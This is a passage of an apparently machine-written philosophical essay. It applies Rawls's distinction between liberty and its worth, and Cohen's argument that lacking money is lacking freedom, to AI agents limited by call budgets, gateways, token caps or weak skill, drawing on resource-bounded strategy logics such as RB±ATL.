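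In RB±ATL, the budget limits only the group whose ability is being checked, and other agents' use of resources does not affect it. RB±ATL is therefore a poor model of ten analysts' agents sharing one account with a model provider. *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (Della Monica, Napoli and Parente, 2013) instead gives agents private money to buy resources from a shared pool, where prices can rise as the pool shrinks. Rivals have unlimited money but cannot take more than the pool contains. An agent with plenty of money may therefore fail because its rivals have emptied the pool. With the paper's limit on how much agents can produce, checking an ability is EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially.

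All these results assume a complete model of the system. Software that checks such models usually reads a compact description, and the system it describes can be exponentially larger. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents with incomplete information can achieve in systems described this way. No algorithm can determine this in polynomial time, even without resource limits and, under one standard definition of ability, even for a single step. An operator is also unlikely to have a complete model of an analysis server, let alone of a language model that uses it. The logic is therefore more useful for stating what a budget removes than for calculating it.

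### Rawls and Cohen on people without money

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, explains any liberty by saying who is free, from which constraint, and to do what. Poverty, ignorance or a lack of means can prevent people from using their rights, but Rawls says that these affect only the worth of liberty, which is the value of rights to the person who holds them. For example, two citizens may have the same legal right to publish a newspaper, but the right is worth more to the one who can afford a printing press. Some philosophers instead count these obstacles as constraints on liberty itself.

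Rawls still thinks unequal worth matters. On his view, society should guarantee everyone the same basic liberties and arrange its economy so that these liberties are worth as much as possible to the worst off. He warns that compensating people for the lower worth of their liberty is not the same as correcting an unequal liberty.

In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen replies that people who lack money lack freedom itself. For the sake of argument, he accepts his opponents' definition of freedom as the absence of interference by other people, including interference someone would face if she tried to act. He then argues that poor people face this kind of interference.

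Cohen's example is a woman too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is physically able to board the train, but the staff will keep her off or remove her. If she tries to take a sweater from a department store without paying, someone will stop her at the door. In both cases, paying would have removed the interference. Cohen concludes that money is unlike strength or intelligence, because its whole purpose is to remove interference.

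Cohen imagines a society without money in which the state gives each person tickets listing the combinations of actions she may perform. If she tries to do anything else, armed force stops her. The tickets plainly determine what she is free to do. He argues that a sum of money has the same effect, even if it exists only as an entry on a computer.

The comparison is not exact, because a shop may refuse to sell the sweater or may give it away, so money is neither always necessary nor always sufficient to get it. Cohen answers that such cases are too rare to matter much. He also accepts that refusing someone a plane ticket differs from refusing her a passport, although both stop her from boarding. Seats are scarce, so giving her one takes it from somebody else, whereas a government can issue her a passport without taking one from anyone else.

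In *Freedom, money and justice as fairness*, Neufeld (2017) agrees with Cohen that money affects freedom but denies that this defeats Rawls's theory. Rawls is concerned with citizens' "moral powers", roughly their capacities to act justly and to form and pursue a view of a good life. Cohen's argument is about interference, so it threatens the theory only if adapted. The adapted argument is that if basic liberties and economic resources both affect the freedom to exercise these powers, it is unclear why the liberties should take priority.

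Neufeld's solution puts people's basic needs ahead of both and includes a right to enough free time. He still thinks Rawls chose his terms badly, because all of these principles affect freedom. On this assessment, Cohen's reply undermines the distinction between liberty and its worth but leaves most of the theory intact.

These philosophers were writing about people and justice, so applying their arguments to software is an analogy. We can use the analogy without assuming that an agent values its freedom or that a budget could wrong it. It is useful only if it helps describe what has stopped the agent.

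### A gateway that blocks a call

Suppose the data-analysis agent has spent its budget and then makes a correctly formed call to the email tool. The agent has permission to use the tool, the mail service is working, and the analyst has approved the recipient, but the gateway checks the agent's balance and rejects the call.

Cohen's account fits this case closely. Like the woman at the station, the agent can do everything the act requires except get past the check. The email would go through if the gateway's records showed a higher number or if someone switched the check off. Saying that the agent was able to send the email and lacked only the means leaves out the program that stopped it.

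The best argument for Rawls's description is that grants and budgets serve different purposes. If two agents have the same grants, but one has a budget of 10 calls and the other 1,000, they have the same permissions but the second can use them much more. An administrator who wants to help the first agent should raise its budget and leave its policies unchanged. This kind of budget also does not single out any type of action, as a ceiling does.

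Rawls also distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. Rules of order at a meeting regulate speech by setting who speaks when, and without them the discussion would be of little use. A ban on defending certain opinions restricts speech. A limit of ten queries a minute on a busy database is like the rules of order, because it can keep the database usable for everyone.

Cohen could accept nearly all of this. He claims only that someone will stop the woman if she tries to go to Glasgow without paying, not that the law forbids her to go. Similarly, the agent's permissions can stay the same even though the gateway will reject its next call. Rawls describes the policy accurately, but Cohen's description is more useful for predicting what will happen to the call.

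Bader's *Liberty and justice* describes another view, on which interference makes someone unfree only if it violates their rights. If it violates no right, a person who was entitled to act remains free to act but becomes unable to. On this view, the agent would be free to send the email but unable to, because the company is entitled to set a budget. If an attacker had drained the budget, the agent might count as unfree, even though the gateway would refuse the call in the same way. This view may suit disputes about justice, but it is poorly suited to describing what software can do.

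Some shortages involve no interference. If a script needs 16 GB of memory and the server has only 8 GB, it fails because the memory does not exist. If the server has 64 GB but the operator has capped the script at 2 GB, the operating system blocks it from using memory that is available. Cohen's argument applies to the cap but not to the small server. RB±ATL represents both cases as an action whose resource requirement exceeds a limit, so it cannot be used to settle the dispute between Cohen and Rawls.

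### A tool the model is too weak to use

Now suppose the company gives a small model unlimited calls to a statistics tool that could show whether late parcels caused the March returns. The harness runs every call, but the model always specifies the wrong comparison, so the finance team never gets a correct answer.

Rawls's description fits this case better. The model has the permission and nothing interferes with its use, but the permission is worth very little to it. Cohen's main argument does not apply. He says that, on his opponents' definition, a paralysed man is free to walk across a square as long as nobody would stop him if he were able to try.

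Still, the model arguably lacks more than the worth of its permission. If an administrator told the finance team that the agent "can" test the effect of late parcels, the team would expect a result. Cohen himself, in a separate paper, rejects the view that a lack of means leaves freedom untouched. The finance team gets no result whether the model is too weak or the budget is spent, but the difference matters to whoever has to fix the problem. This model needs a simpler tool or a more capable replacement, and a larger budget would not help.

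RB±ATL doesn't capture this difference, because the right sequence of calls exists and fits within the agent's resources. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) adds a second limit, on the complexity of the strategy. The paper represents a strategy as a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action" and measures its complexity by the number of symbols in the conditions. An agent then has an ability only if some strategy for it has a complexity of at most k and uses at most b resources in total.

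Suppose the simplest successful strategy for the March returns has a complexity of 12 and uses 5 units of resources. An agent limited to a complexity of 8 fails with any budget, while an agent that can handle a complexity of 12 fails if its budget is only 4 units. Checking whether an agent can succeed within a complexity limit k and a budget b is fast if both are fixed in advance, but much harder if they can vary. The complexity measure, which counts symbols, was meant to capture strategies that people could follow, and it would be a crude way to describe a language model's skill.

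*Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) limits ability differently, counting only strategies that an agent can compute within a given amount of time or memory. This is closer to what we mean by a weak model, but this kind of ability is hard to check. The paper identifies only a few decidable cases, including a single agent in one fixed game.

With language models, a tight budget and a lack of skill are harder to separate than Cohen's examples suggest. Having money for a train fare does not affect how well a passenger reasons, but a model reasons by producing tokens, so a token cap limits how long it can reason as well as how much else it can do. If the cap makes the model answer too soon, the answer may be wrong and look like a lack of skill, with no blocked call to show that the cap was the cause.

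A larger budget can also make up for a lack of skill. Suppose a model chooses the right comparison in 5% of independent attempts, and a reliable check can identify it. The model then has about a 40% chance of success in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. If it fails after 10 attempts, its low success rate and its small budget both help explain the failure. Cohen similarly treats money as one of several conditions someone must meet to buy something.

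### Acts, outcomes and latent ability

Whether a limit removes an ability depends on whether "ability" refers to a single act, an outcome or the model's latent ability. The table shows the answers for the two cases.

| | The gateway refuses because the budget is spent | The model is too weak and its calls are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent perform the act now? | No | It can call the tool but cannot use it correctly |
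| Can the agent bring about the outcome? | Only by another route | Only by another route that it can manage |
| Has the limit changed the model's latent ability? | No | There is no limit, and the model lacked the ability from the start |

An agent that has spent its budget cannot perform even one act that draws on it until somebody raises or resets the budget. An agent that has spent only part of its budget may still be able to perform any one act, but not some combinations of acts. This fits Cohen's description of a sum of money as a licence for "a disjunction of conjunctions of actions". Suppose the agent has 4 units, the costs are as before and the steps can happen in any order. It can read and compare, compare and email, or read and email, but it cannot do all three.

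Both descriptions are partly right about this case. The agent has lost the ability to use all its permissions together, as Cohen's account implies. Each permission is also worth less, as Rawls would say, because using one now means giving up another. Bader makes a related point about property. Everyone may be free to dispose of what they own, but a person with few possessions has fewer ways to do so.

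An outcome is lost only if no other route leads to it. If the agent could read the table and compare the products with one script that uses 3 units, 4 units would be enough for it to send the summary after all. Another program might act for the agent, as when the nightly program applied the agent's corrections to the orders table. RB±ATL can express this by including such programs in the group A.

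The same limit can remove an outcome for one model and leave it open to another. In Bader's example, a wall between two places stops everyone from strolling across, but someone who can climb it can still reach the other side. Similarly, a weak model with 4 units might never combine two steps in a script, while a stronger one would. If one model fails a test, there may still be a route that it did not find in those runs.

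External limits don't change an agent's underlying ability. If an agent can't send its summary because it has only 4 units, giving it 5 lets it do so without further training. But a model too small to choose the right comparison will keep choosing the wrong one until someone improves or replaces it.

We could therefore say that a budget only suspends an ability. This is the right view for deciding whether to release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because people who download them can run the model without the company's gateway. But a suspended ability has no effects while the limit holds. If the agent's budget is too small to send the finance team a summary this afternoon, the team won't receive one from it, even though the agent could have sent one with a larger budget.

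A permission that an agent cannot use now can still matter later. In an appendix, Cohen considers the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's suggestion that people may value a liberty they cannot use now because they may be able to use it in future. Cohen answers that this gives them a reason to value the liberty later, not now. An administrator should not wait to consider an agent's unused permissions, because the agent can use them again as soon as its budget resets.
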